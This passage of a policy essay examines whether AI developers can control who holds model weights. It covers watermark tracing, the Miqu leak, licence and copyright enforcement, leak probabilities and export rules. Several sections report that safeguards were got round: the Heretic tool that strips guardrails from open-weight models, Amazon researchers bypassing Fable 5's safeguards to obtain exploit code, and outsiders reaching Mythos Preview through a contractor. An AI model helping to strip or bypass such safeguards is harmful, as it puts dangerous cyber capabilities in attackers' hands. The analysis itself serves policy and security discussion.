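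The studios had an easier starting point than most model developers. Their recipients were known professionals with much more to lose than a stranger who fills in a web form, because their careers depended on the industry and many belonged to an academy that could expel them.

### Whether tracing stopped the leaks

Tracing did not stop screener leaks, though it may have prevented some. In 2008, four years after the Caridi case, fewer Oscar screeners leaked than in any of the previous five seasons. But the Los Angeles Times (2008) concluded, using data from Andy Baio, who tracks Oscar piracy, that watermarks and enforcement probably did not cause the drop. In 2017 every Best Picture contender was available by torrent, according to the BBC's *How the Oscars became high season for film piracy* (2017). The founder of the piracy news site TorrentFreak told the BBC that the copies probably came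 from people who handled the screeners before they reached voters.

Screener leaks eventually became rare. TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed* used Baio's figures to show that screeners of nearly all nominated films leaked in the early 2000s, compared with about half in the 2010s and under 10% in 2021. It attributed the decline mostly to streaming and earlier home releases, which let pirates copy films from legal services instead. In 2021, high-quality copies of all the nominated films still leaked before the ceremony.

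Some evidence suggests that enforcement helped. Screener leaks almost stopped in late 2022, around the time of action against EVO, a group known for leaking them, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirates Surprise as Oscar-Nominated Movie Screeners Leak Online Again* (2025). Two more screeners leaked in January 2025, apparently from online viewing services.

The Academy now streams individually marked films to more than 10,000 members in 102 countries, according to Brightcove's *How the Academy Awards secured films for Oscar® voters* (2025). Brightcove, which helped build the system, calls it a barrier against piracy but gives no figures for leaks. Marks can't help much when insiders share films outside such a system. Van der Sar (2025), in *‘Leaked’ Prerelease Films Were Shared on Vimeo by Industry Insiders*, reported that several leaked films had been publicly available on the video site Vimeo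 for weeks or months.

For open-weight models, the equivalent of a streaming release would be a similar model that anyone can download lawfully. People would then have less reason to leak the marked model, whether or not the developer could trace them.

### The Mistral leak of January 2024

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, linked to it on 4chan that day. VentureBeat reported that the model scored close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Its page gave the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and people guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer digits. The page offered three quantised versions, ranging from 25.5 to 48.8 GB.

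Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's. He attributed the leak to an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer and described the leaked copy as "quantised (and watermarked)". He said it was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Mistral had finished the main training on the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B.

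Mensch did not explain what the watermark was. If it was the same in every customer's copy, Mistral could have used it to confirm that the model was its own, but not to find out who had leaked it. With a different watermark for each customer, Mistral could have identified the company whose copy leaked. Identifying an employee would then have required a separate copy for each member of staff, or help from the customer.

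Mistral may not have needed the watermark. With only a few customers, it could have compared the leaked files with its delivery records or asked the customers directly. The employee might also have confessed. A false match was also very unlikely with so few customers. If each customer had a one-in-a-million chance of matching by accident, the chance of an innocent match among ten customers would be about 1 in 100,000.

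The watermark's durability is just as uncertain. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, a user asked whether the leaker had removed the watermark by quantising the model, and nobody from Mistral answered. Another user replied that the version Mistral gave its partners was already quantised, which fits Mensch's description.

That discussion was attached to Mistral's most visible response, a pull request from Mensch titled "Might consider attribution". He did not ask on the page for the model to be removed. The change history of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* credits the resulting edit to both him and the uploader, so the anonymous uploader, or someone else with control of the account, had accepted an edit from the head of the company whose model it was. The edited page, Hugging Face's *miqu 70b*, has the words "Leaked from" above a large M made of text characters,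 apparently Mistral's logo.

The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to remove the model. Mensch did not publicly name the customer or the employee, and there is no public record of a lawsuit, a dismissal or a cancelled contract. Mistral may have dealt with the matter privately. It also had reasons to avoid a public dispute, since the model was old and the leak had drawn attention to the quality of its work.

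Others soon built on the leaked files. One user converted them back to 16-bit weights, and Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* describes a larger model that alternates blocks of layers from that conversion with blocks from another model. If Mistral's watermark was in the weights, the larger model may contain parts of it. About a year after the leak, all three original files were still available on miqudev's page.

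## What can a licensor enforce in law?

A developer can probably enforce its licence against someone who accepted it, although a court might reject some of the terms and award very little money. The developer would usually need to rely on copyright to act against a stranger who found the weights on a torrent, and there are good reasons to doubt that copyright covers weights.

No court appears to have decided either question for an open-weight model. Gloaguen and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was no precedent on whether such licences are enforceable. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Henderson and Lemley found that AI developers had suspended the accounts of some people who broke their terms, but had never sought damages or a court order.

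### Who has agreed to the licence

A contract binds only the people who made it, but a copyright owner can enforce copyright against anyone, including people who have never dealt with the owner.

Marta Kovač, the linguist in Zagreb, clicked "I Accept" on Meta's form. Lawyers call this kind of agreement a clickwrap, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, enforces them. It does not enforce browsewraps, which are terms posted on a site that supposedly bind anyone who uses it. The court's view matters because the Llama 3.2 licence requires all disputes to be heard in California's courts. Kovač lives in the European Union, so her contract would be with Meta's Irish company, but California law would still govern it.

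Suppose a recipient's copy reaches a torrent and a student in Lima downloads it. The student hasn't clicked to accept the licence and may never have seen it. Meta's terms are written to bind anyone who uses the weights, much like a browsewrap, which treats using a website as agreeing to its terms. In January 2024 a federal court in California rejected a similar argument when Meta claimed that Bright Data had broken its terms by collecting Facebook and Instagram posts. Bright Data could see the posts without logging in, so the terms did not apply to it.

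Meta would have a better argument if the student had used a re-upload that displayed the licence, because he would at least have had notice of it.

Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions on an object or a piece of software against its later owners. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would help AI developers, who may not own any property that the restrictions could attach to. That leaves the developer with a claim against Kovač for passing on the file, if her licence forbade it.

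### Whether a promise not to share would hold

Even Kovač's own promises may not all be enforceable. State law governs contracts, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption can apply even to material that has no copyright, because one purpose of the rule is to stop states from protecting what Congress left free to copy.

Courts disagree about how far preemption reaches contracts. Many ask whether the contract claim involves an extra element that a copyright claim lacks. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one federal appeals court enforced a term in packaged software that banned commercial use of a database. In 2022 another rejected the lyrics site Genius's claim that Google had broken its terms by copying lyrics. The court decided that Genius was in effect claiming control over reproduction, which copyright law already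 governs. In 2024 Judge William Alsup, in California, ruled against the social network X in its case over Bright Data's scraping. He reasoned that X could not use its terms to create a private copyright system for posts it did not own.

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to be the terms most likely to be enforced in court. A ban on impersonating real people, for example, protects privacy and has little to do with copying. They expect courts to throw out many restraints on copying itself.

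This is a serious problem for per-recipient copies. A developer would want a promise not to pass the file on in order to sue a licensee whose marked copy leaked, but few other terms in a licence resemble copyright so closely. Promises to keep the file secure, report a theft and leave the mark alone might be easier to enforce, since copyright imposes no such duties. A court that followed *ProCD* would probably enforce all of these promises.

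### Does copyright cover weights?

If it does, the developer can sue the student in Lima whether or not he agreed to anything, provided it can find him.

One argument for protection is that people who share weights copy the whole file, not just some useful idea in it. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a federal appeals court held that copying a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, infringes copyright even though people cannot read it. Weights are also an unreadable file that controls what a computer does. A developer could add that its staff made many choices about which data to use and how to train the model, and that copyright can protect an original selection of other people's writing.

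Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect weights in most cases, mainly because no person writes them. Object code is a translation of text that programmers wrote, whereas an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The US Copyright Office requires a human to have exercised creative control over a work, and it compares prompting an AI system to instructing a commissioned artist. Its guidance covers only what AI systems generate. Henderson and Lemley extend it to weights because developers choose the data and the training method but not the individual numbers.

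They also argue that weights are functional. The Copyright Act does not protect any "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation", and weights can be seen as a procedure for turning an input into an output.

Data selection is also a difficult basis for a copyright claim, because developers mostly collect and filter their data automatically, and taking everything available on the internet is not a creative choice. Even if copyright protected the collection, the model would not necessarily count as a copy of it. The United States has no separate database right that developers could use instead.

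A developer could train its model to memorise text it owned, then argue that anyone copying the weights was copying the text. Henderson and Lemley call this technically dubious. The argument would also be awkward for a company facing lawsuits from authors who say its models contain their books.

The software that runs a model probably does have copyright, but that offers little protection because other people can write their own. One such program, llama.cpp, appeared within weeks of LLaMA's release. Marking each copy with a randomly chosen codeword would not strengthen the developer's position much, since the codeword involves no creative expression.

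The argument against copyright in model weights seems stronger, but it is untested. Scholars have raised similar doubts about Canadian and European law. Meta won the best-known ruling on Llama, *Kadrey v. Meta*, in June 2025, after thirteen authors objected to the use of their books in training (Sookman, 2025). The judge found that use highly transformative, which helped Meta's fair-use defence, but did not decide whether Meta owned any copyright in the resulting weights.

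### Other federal claims

The law against computer hacking would reach few holders of leaked weights. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break it merely by misusing information they were allowed to access. Someone who uses another person's link to download weights from Meta's server, as Shawn Presser did in 2023, faces more risk, because Meta has not given that person access. The student in Lima, who never connects to Meta's server, does not face that risk.

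The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) also prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. But someone who downloads openly posted weights does not break a lock. The Copyright Office has also taken the position that getting around a model's safeguards, including by fine-tuning, does not violate this rule.

Trade secret law can protect information that has no copyright, as long as the owner keeps it secret. A developer that sends its weights to a few partners under confidentiality agreements could use it, but one that gives them to anybody who fills in a form would struggle to argue that they are secret, especially if the licence allows sharing.

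### The takedown notice of March 2023

Meta used copyright against the LLaMA leak by sending takedown notices. The DMCA shields websites from liability for what their users post if the sites follow its rules for removing material. Without that protection, even one infringement claim could cost a site up to $150,000, according to GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*. Hosts therefore have good reason to comply without checking whether the claim is right.

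On 20 March 2023, the company OpSec Online sent GitHub a notice on Meta's behalf, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). It named one page, Presser's llama-dl, which told people how to download the weights from the copy he had put on Cloudflare's R2. OpSec stated that Meta owned the copyright or exclusive rights in LLaMA, and asked GitHub to remove access and take action against the account holder. OpSec did not explain why copyright would protect LLaMA's weights.

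Many people had already made their own copies, known as forks, of Presser's GitHub repository. GitHub does not normally remove forks along with the original, because their owners may have changed them or may have a right to use the material. It makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories if the claimant states that it reviewed a representative number of the forks and believes that all or most of them infringe to the same extent. OpSec used GitHub's suggested wording for this statement verbatim, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network, including Presser's.

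One email about one page affected 402 other pages. GitHub checks that a notice meets the formal requirements and leaves the two sides to settle the merits, so these removals are not evidence that copyright protects weights.

### Presser's counter-notice

A user who thinks a removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. A draft for llama-dl, dated 31 March 2023, argued that LLaMA had no copyright. It reads like a chatbot's answer to a prompt, and still had blanks for the sender's name and address. It gave four reasons:

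- Meta had trained LLaMA on publicly available data, most of which was in the public domain.
- The model had learned facts and ideas, which copyright does not cover.
- The information in the model could not be separated from the way the model expressed it.
- The model was a functional product of mathematics and computation.

The first reason is wrong, because a book or article that anyone can read online is usually still under copyright. The last reason is close to one of the two main objections Henderson and Lemley later raised. The draft left out their other main objection, that no human had written the weights.

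Presser disputed the takedown. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider report, says the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright. It is unclear whether he sent the same draft. GitHub restored the page, and Meta appears to have taken no further legal action.

GitHub restored Presser's page because Meta did not sue, not because anyone ruled in his favour. After a counter-notice, GitHub restores the material unless the claimant shows within 10 to 14 days that it has gone to court.

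Meta has not explained why. It had little to gain, because the weights had already spread widely and a judge might have ruled that it had no copyright in them. Presser also took a risk, because anyone who sends a counter-notice must give their name and address and agree that a US federal court can hear the case. Many people who post leaked files would not want to do that, so a weak takedown notice can succeed because nobody challenges it.

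### Why the torrent survived

GitHub's removals made the weights slightly harder to find but did not delete them. The removed pages held instructions, while the files were on R2 and on the computers of everyone sharing the torrent. Meta could send a notice to a company hosting a copy, but a torrent has no central host.

People also had many other ways to find the torrent. A newcomer needed only a magnet link, a line of text that tells a torrent program which files to look for and is short enough to paste into a chat message. Besides the pull request offering the torrent, another on 4 March listed copies of the weights on Hugging Face, according to Wikipedia's *Llama (language model)*. To stop the torrent, Meta would have had to find the people sharing it and persuade or force nearly all of them to stop.

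### The notice to the Heretic project in 2026

In May 2026, Meta went after a different kind of copy, the modified versions of Llama published by the project behind Heretic, a free program that removes the safeguards from open-weight models. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used the program to make over 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reprinted in The Irish Times, 2026).

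A company representing Meta emailed the Heretic project a legal notice. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that the project announced it was "recanting" the Llama derivatives and had removed them from every weight repository it controlled. The notice does not appear to be public. AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* describes the removal as compliance with Meta's demands but does not give the legal grounds.

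The Llama licence lets people publish modified versions, so Meta would have needed to identify some other breach. One possible basis is the acceptable use policy, which the licence makes binding.

The project did not concede that Meta was right. In its statement, it sarcastically praised Llama as one of the 200 best language models, behind 168 others from 23 competitors. It also pointed out that Meta was facing lawsuits and investigations over how it had created Llama.

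Llama derivatives that other people had made with Heretic and posted from their own accounts remained available, because the project could not take them down. Modified versions of other companies' models also remained available, since Meta did not control them, and the program was still on GitHub when the Financial Times tested it. GitHub told the newspaper that it allows source code that could be used to develop malware because such code has educational value and helps security researchers.

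The project also began preparing for further removals. In a post on GitHub declaring itself "under attack", the Heretic Project reviewed how much it depended on individual companies:

- **The program's source code** was on GitHub, with a read-only copy on Codeberg, a German site.
- **The models** were almost all on Hugging Face, though a few people had uploaded some to ModelScope, a Chinese site.
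- **Official releases of the program** later became available over IPFS, a network that lets people fetch files from one another's computers. Each release is only 200 to 300 kilobytes, so it costs almost nothing to keep a copy.

Meta got a quick result without a lawsuit, at least for the project's own pages. It did not need a mark to find the project, because the project had published the models openly. Someone who expected a legal notice could post the same models anonymously, and the project responded by looking for ways of sharing that no single company could shut off.

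### Termination and deletion

The Llama 3.2 licence lets Meta end the agreement if a licensee breaches any term. Meta doesn't have to give a warning or time to fix the breach. Once the agreement ends, the licensee must delete the weights and stop using them.

The licence gives Meta no way to check whether Kovač has deleted her copy. She doesn't have to certify that she has, or let anyone inspect her computer. A company that kept using a model without permission would be easier to catch, because it may have auditors, customers and employees who would notice.

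Termination is also weaker if weights have no copyright. Without an ordinary open-source licence, the user would be infringing copyright, so losing the licence means losing the right to use the software. The Llama licence grants permission under whatever rights Meta has in the model. If Meta has none, Kovač never needed that permission, and only her contractual promise to delete the weights would oblige her to stop using them.

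Ending Kovač's licence would not delete anyone else's copy either. The licence does not address what happens to people who received the weights from her before Meta terminated it. Those recipients could argue that they have their own agreements with Meta and have done nothing wrong.

### What it would cost to prove a breach

If a developer had adopted a stricter licence that banned sharing, and Kovač's marked copy appeared on a torrent, the developer would have to prove that she leaked it and show which version of the licence she had accepted.

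A lawsuit could also endanger the marking scheme. Kovač's lawyers would want their own expert to repeat the test. With PPMoE, the developer might then have to hand over the secret phrases or the adapters, which an attacker could use to find and remove the marks in other recipients' copies. A judge could restrict who saw them, but the developer would still have to trust outsiders with secrets that protect every copy.

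Even if the developer won, it might not recover much. Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and a developer that gives its model away loses no sales when somebody shares it. Copyright awards can be higher because US law allows fixed awards without proof of loss. Carmine Caridi had to pay $300,000 over two leaked films, the maximum of $150,000 for each. A developer without copyright could write a fixed sum into its licence, but courts may refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment.

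Under the Llama 3.2 licence, licensees agree to cover Meta against claims by other people that arise from their use or distribution of the model, which could be expensive. If Kovač lawfully shared a fine-tuned model and a fraud victim sued Meta over what a stranger did with it, Meta could try to recover its costs from her, though it is not clear that a court would allow this.

### One licensee or thousands of strangers

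The developer's position gets worse as the weights move further from the person who accepted the licence.

| Who has the weights | Contract claim | Copyright claim, if weights qualify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licensee who clicked "I Accept" | Yes, for terms a court will enforce | Yes, if she went beyond the licence | Proving the breach and the loss |
| Someone who used a re-upload displaying the licence | Arguable | Yes, if he went beyond the licence | Finding out who he is |
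| Someone who used a torrent and never saw the licence | Probably not | Yes | Finding thousands of people like him |
| A website hosting an unauthorised copy | No, unless it accepted the licence | A takedown notice may be enough | Copies on other sites |

The developer knows Kovač's name and employer, and a lawsuit could damage Kovač's career. For the student in Lima, the developer may have only a network address, which could belong to a shared household or a VPN. To identify him, the developer would probably need a court to order an internet provider to release its records. If identifying each person cost $2,000, identifying 3,000 holders would cost $6 million before any case began. Each country would apply its own law on whether weights have copyright, and most defendants would have little money.

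Suing Kovač would be much cheaper and might make other licensees more careful, but it would not remove the file from anyone else's computer. Henderson and Lemley make a similar point about companies trying to stop a competitor. A claim against the first user may be "cold comfort" if that user is an individual or a small business and the competitor never signed anything.

Developers can instead press the sites that host copies to remove them, as Meta did in 2023, but this may be becoming less effective. A court has ruled that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if its own conduct was deliberately wrong, and that merely knowing about the infringement is not enough. GitHub welcomed the ruling. It still processes takedown notices, but a host that ignored one might now face less risk.

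Developers also have their own reasons to avoid court. Most trained their models on material collected from other people's websites, sometimes against the owners' terms. A company that sued to enforce its own terms could help establish a rule that others would use against it, or it could lose and weaken every licence in the industry. Henderson and Lemley suggest that this partly explains why developers have been so reluctant to sue.

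They recommend that legislators ban specific harmful uses of AI directly, instead of relying on developers to prohibit them in licences. California relies partly on licences, since its AI Transparency Act requires certain terms to accompany models. A direct ban would apply to the student in Lima only if Peru had passed one or if his actions came under another country's law. But prosecutors would not have to prove that anybody owned the weights or that he had clicked "I Accept".

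## Can access control hold as the number of recipients grows?

Access control could plausibly hold among a few dozen carefully chosen recipients, but it is very unlikely to hold among 100,000. One leak can make the weights available to everyone, so each new recipient adds to the risk even if nearly all recipients are trustworthy. Tracing and identity checks could make each recipient less likely to leak, but probably not by enough to offset growth on that scale.

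### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose each recipient has a probability *p* of leaking the weights in a given year, and no recipient's behaviour affects another's. One recipient keeps the file safe with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* recipients keep it safe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Nobody appears to have measured *p* for model weights. If it were 0.001, the chance of a leak within a year would be about 4% with 40 recipients and 63% with 1,000, and a leak would be practically certain with 100,000. The average wait for the first leak would be about 25 years with 40 recipients, a year with 1,000 and less than four days with 100,000.

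To keep the yearly risk of a leak below 5% with 100,000 recipients, a developer would need each recipient's yearly chance of leaking the file to be below about one in two million. That would be hard to achieve when recipients store the file on ordinary laptops and shared university servers.

All this assumes a licence that forbids sharing, unlike the one for Llama 3.2.

### How much tracing could help

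Tracing lowers *p* by discouraging people who would otherwise leak on purpose. It has much less effect on theft, because a hacker who steals Marta Kovač's copy from her laptop has little reason to care that the mark identifies her. A foreign intelligence service might even prefer that it does. Tracing could still prevent some thefts indirectly, since Kovač might encrypt her laptop because she knows the copy can be traced to her.

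Suppose that, of the 0.001 yearly risk, 0.0007 comes from deliberate leaks and 0.0003 from theft and accidents. The split is invented, but it shows how much deterrence could achieve:

| Recipients | No deterrence | Tracing halves deliberate leaks | Tracing stops all deliberate leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 48% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

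A developer that accepts a 5% yearly risk of a leak could have about 50 recipients without tracing, or about 170 if tracing stopped every deliberate leak. In practice, the limit with tracing would be lower than 170, because some recipients would give false names and some would not believe that the developer could identify them.

### When leaks are not independent

The formula can overstate the chance of a leak when recipients share a weakness. Suppose 1,000 recipients keep their copies with the same cloud company, and the only danger is a break-in there, with a yearly probability of 0.001. The yearly chance of a leak is then 0.1%, while the formula gives 63%. But a thief who broke in would get 1,000 differently marked copies at once, far more than a marking scheme is likely to withstand.

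The formula can also understate the danger, because *p* probably rises with the number of recipients. A developer's first 40 recipients may be organisations it has worked with for years, but a public application form also attracts people who apply in order to leak the file. A larger group is also more likely to include somebody careless, and a thief can look for the recipient with the worst security.

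The risk of a leak may also be highest just after a model's release, when demand for it is greatest. If LLaMA had 1,000 approved recipients in its first week, each with a 0.001 chance of leaking it over a year, and that risk were spread evenly, the chance of a leak that week would have been only about 2%. It leaked almost immediately, though one event can't establish the true rate. After the first leak, other recipients have little reason to leak the same model, which makes it hard to estimate *p* by counting leaks.

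The register of recipients can also undercount the people able to leak the file. If 40 companies each let 50 employees use it, 2,000 people can leak it. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so within a year, the chance of a leak that year is about 86%, compared with 4% if each company is counted as one person.

### Requests and downloads for Llama

Meta's models reached far more than a small group of people. When it announced Llama 2 in July 2023, Meta said researchers had made more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA. It did not say how many it had approved. Many of the requests probably came after the leak, when applicants could get the weights even if Meta rejected them.

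Llama 2 was open to businesses as well, and requests came in much faster. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reported more than 150,000 download requests in the first week.

Since then Meta has mostly published download totals, which are much larger. Meta's *Celebrating 1 Billion Downloads of Llama* (2025) announced the first billion in March 2025. By 29 April the total was 1.2 billion, up from 650 million the previous December, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Meta reports that its Llama AI models have been downloaded 1.2 billion*. Meta does not appear to have announced a later total.

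Counts from Hugging Face are more recent but leave out downloads from other sources. *The ATOM Report* reports 476 million Llama downloads there between November 2023 and March 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Hugging Face counted 227 million downloads of all Meta's models from the start of 2026 to mid-August.

These totals count downloads, not people. A rented server that fetches a new copy every morning adds 365 downloads a year, and one engineer may run dozens of them. But the number of recipients is likely to be large. If the average recipient accounted for 1,000 of Llama's 1.2 billion downloads, there would be 1.2 million recipients. Even if tracing stopped all deliberate leaks, the 0.0003 risk from theft and accidents would produce about 360 leaks a year.

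### The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026 outsiders got past the access controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which were among the strictest any AI company had set up. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic had let a chosen group, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, use it for defence. Anthropic kept the model on hosted systems and distributed no weights.

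Bloomberg reported that members of a private Discord chat group started using Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group combined the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, with information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company, and guessed where the model was. Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks.

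Anthropic said it was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access to the model through a vendor's systems, and that it had no sign of the activity spreading further. It does not seem that any result of the investigation has been published. The outsiders apparently had access to the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did, according to a Tech Brew headline (2026).

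David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach was "bound to happen". Anthropic had given access to only about 40 companies, but he estimated that thousands of their employees could probably use the model. He said each additional person made a breach more likely, which is close to the reasoning behind the formula. The breach reportedly came through a contractor, though, so even a full count of the companies' employees might have missed that route. A developer has to count everyone who can reach the model, including people who test it or maintain the computers it runs on.

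Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could cut off the intruders once it found them. But hosting did not make detection automatic, since they reportedly still had access two weeks later.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Two months later, Anthropic had to exclude people by nationality but found that it couldn't. On 9 June it had released two more hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, again without distributing weights. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of trusted partners.

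On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that, effective immediately, it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that evening.

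The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its account suggests that the shutdown denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere.

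The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupted more harmless programming work. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

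A developer would find it easier to check nationality before a download than during a conversation with a hosted model. It could spend several days on each application and ask for a passport. An IP address or a bank card is not enough, because a Croatian living in Boston may have both from the US. However, the developer could not undo a mistaken approval once the weights had been downloaded. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order would have arrived after three days of downloads, and those copies would have kept working.

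Licensees would then need checks of their own. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies using a controlled model might have to keep it from foreign employees and contractors, and from internal software that sends requests to it automatically. A university that received weights on the same terms would have to check every student and visitor who used its computers.

### Export rules for published weights

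In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations) but exempted published weights. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send a private model to one foreign company, while another developer could post a similar model online without one.

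The exemption for published information might not have covered per-recipient copies. Under US export rules, information generally counts as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. A model under Apache 2.0 could meet that condition, since Kovač would be free to share it. But a marked copy is useful for tracing only if the licence forbids her to share it, so an official could have argued that the developer had never published the model. A developer that adopted a stricter gate could have taken on export duties that an ungated competitor avoided.

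In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the department announced that it was withdrawing it and promised a replacement. No general replacement for the controls on weights appears to be in force. The June 2026 order was a letter to one company about two named models. It was also legally unusual, because it treated access to a model on someone else's server as an export. Sending a weight file abroad fits the ordinary meaning of "export" much better.

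Files are still not easy to control. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) says that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than those on physical goods. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points, but that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Officials would therefore have to act before publication.

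### The case for verified identity and licensing

Identity checks let a developer give a dangerous capability to people who need it without giving it to everyone. Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to find and fix 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser. If Anthropic could not have chosen who used the model, it would have had to withhold it from Mozilla or offer it to criminals too.

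The argument is stronger for weights than for hosted models. Anthropic could offer Fable 5 to the public because its classifiers checked what people asked for. Someone who downloads weights can leave out the classifiers, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that people can often easily remove a model's other safeguards. The developer's main remaining control is then its choice of recipients, and to use it, the developer would need to know who they are.

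Unlike a private agreement, a government licence could bind people who never accepted the developer's terms, because legislators could make it an offence to hold certain weights without permission. The United States already has a comparable system for the most dangerous pathogens. Laboratories that keep them must register, and the government checks the background of staff who handle them. Anthropic objected to the June order but thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

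Supporters can also reply that a gate doesn't have to last for ever. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. A developer might therefore need to protect a new model for only about six months before attackers could download something similar. If each of 100 recipients had a yearly leak risk of 0.001, the chance of a leak in that time would be about 5%. Defenders could use the delay to find and fix flaws. With 100,000 recipients at the same risk, the developer could not expect any useful delay.

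AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, has a stricter gate than Llama. DeepMind makes the weights available for non-commercial work to academics who apply, and decides each request itself. Its terms forbid recipients to share the weights outside their own organisation. A developer of per-recipient copies would need much the same terms. But DeepMind's reasons may be partly commercial, since a sister company uses the technology to develop drugs. Within months of AlphaFold 3's publication, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a competing model of similar accuracy, for anyone to use.

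### Privacy, excluded researchers and free speech

A developer that checked passports for 100,000 people would have a valuable collection of identity documents to protect. If hackers stole it, they could use the documents to apply for weights in other people's names. The developer's register of recipients would also show who had which model, and a government could demand it. Many people run models on their own computers because they don't want a company to have records of their work. Stricter control of hosted models has already reduced privacy, since Anthropic adopted a requirement to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks.

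Identity checks could also exclude many of the researchers who would study a model's faults. Nationality is a poor guide to intentions, and the June order excluded even foreign employees of the company that built the models. Kovač could prove who she is and still be refused because she is Croatian. An independent researcher might have the right passport but no university to vouch for them. A criminal with a stolen identity could pass both the nationality and affiliation checks.

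In the United States, a licensing system would also face a free speech challenge, because courts are suspicious of laws that require people to get official permission to publish. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit treated encryption source code as speech and ruled against the government's export licences for it, although the court later withdrew the opinion. But programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, and nobody can read billions of weights that way. Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections. These normally include clear criteria, a quick decision and a right to go to court. The June order had few of these protections, and according to Anthropic, the government's letter did not give details of its security concern.

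These objections are strongest against checks on every open-weight model and weaker against a system that covers a handful of models with dangerous abilities. But someone would have to choose those models, and companies would have reason to argue for including their competitors' products.

### Unrestricted foreign models

The strongest practical objection is that people who fail an American identity check can download a Chinese model instead. Hedlin lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open-weight models. They are also widely used. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in 2026, roughly nine times Meta's total.

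According to *The ATOM Report*, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by February 2026 they were the basis for 70% of new adapted models. A stricter gate on Llama or Muse Spark Open could push more developers towards models whose makers ask for no identification. For this reason, Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

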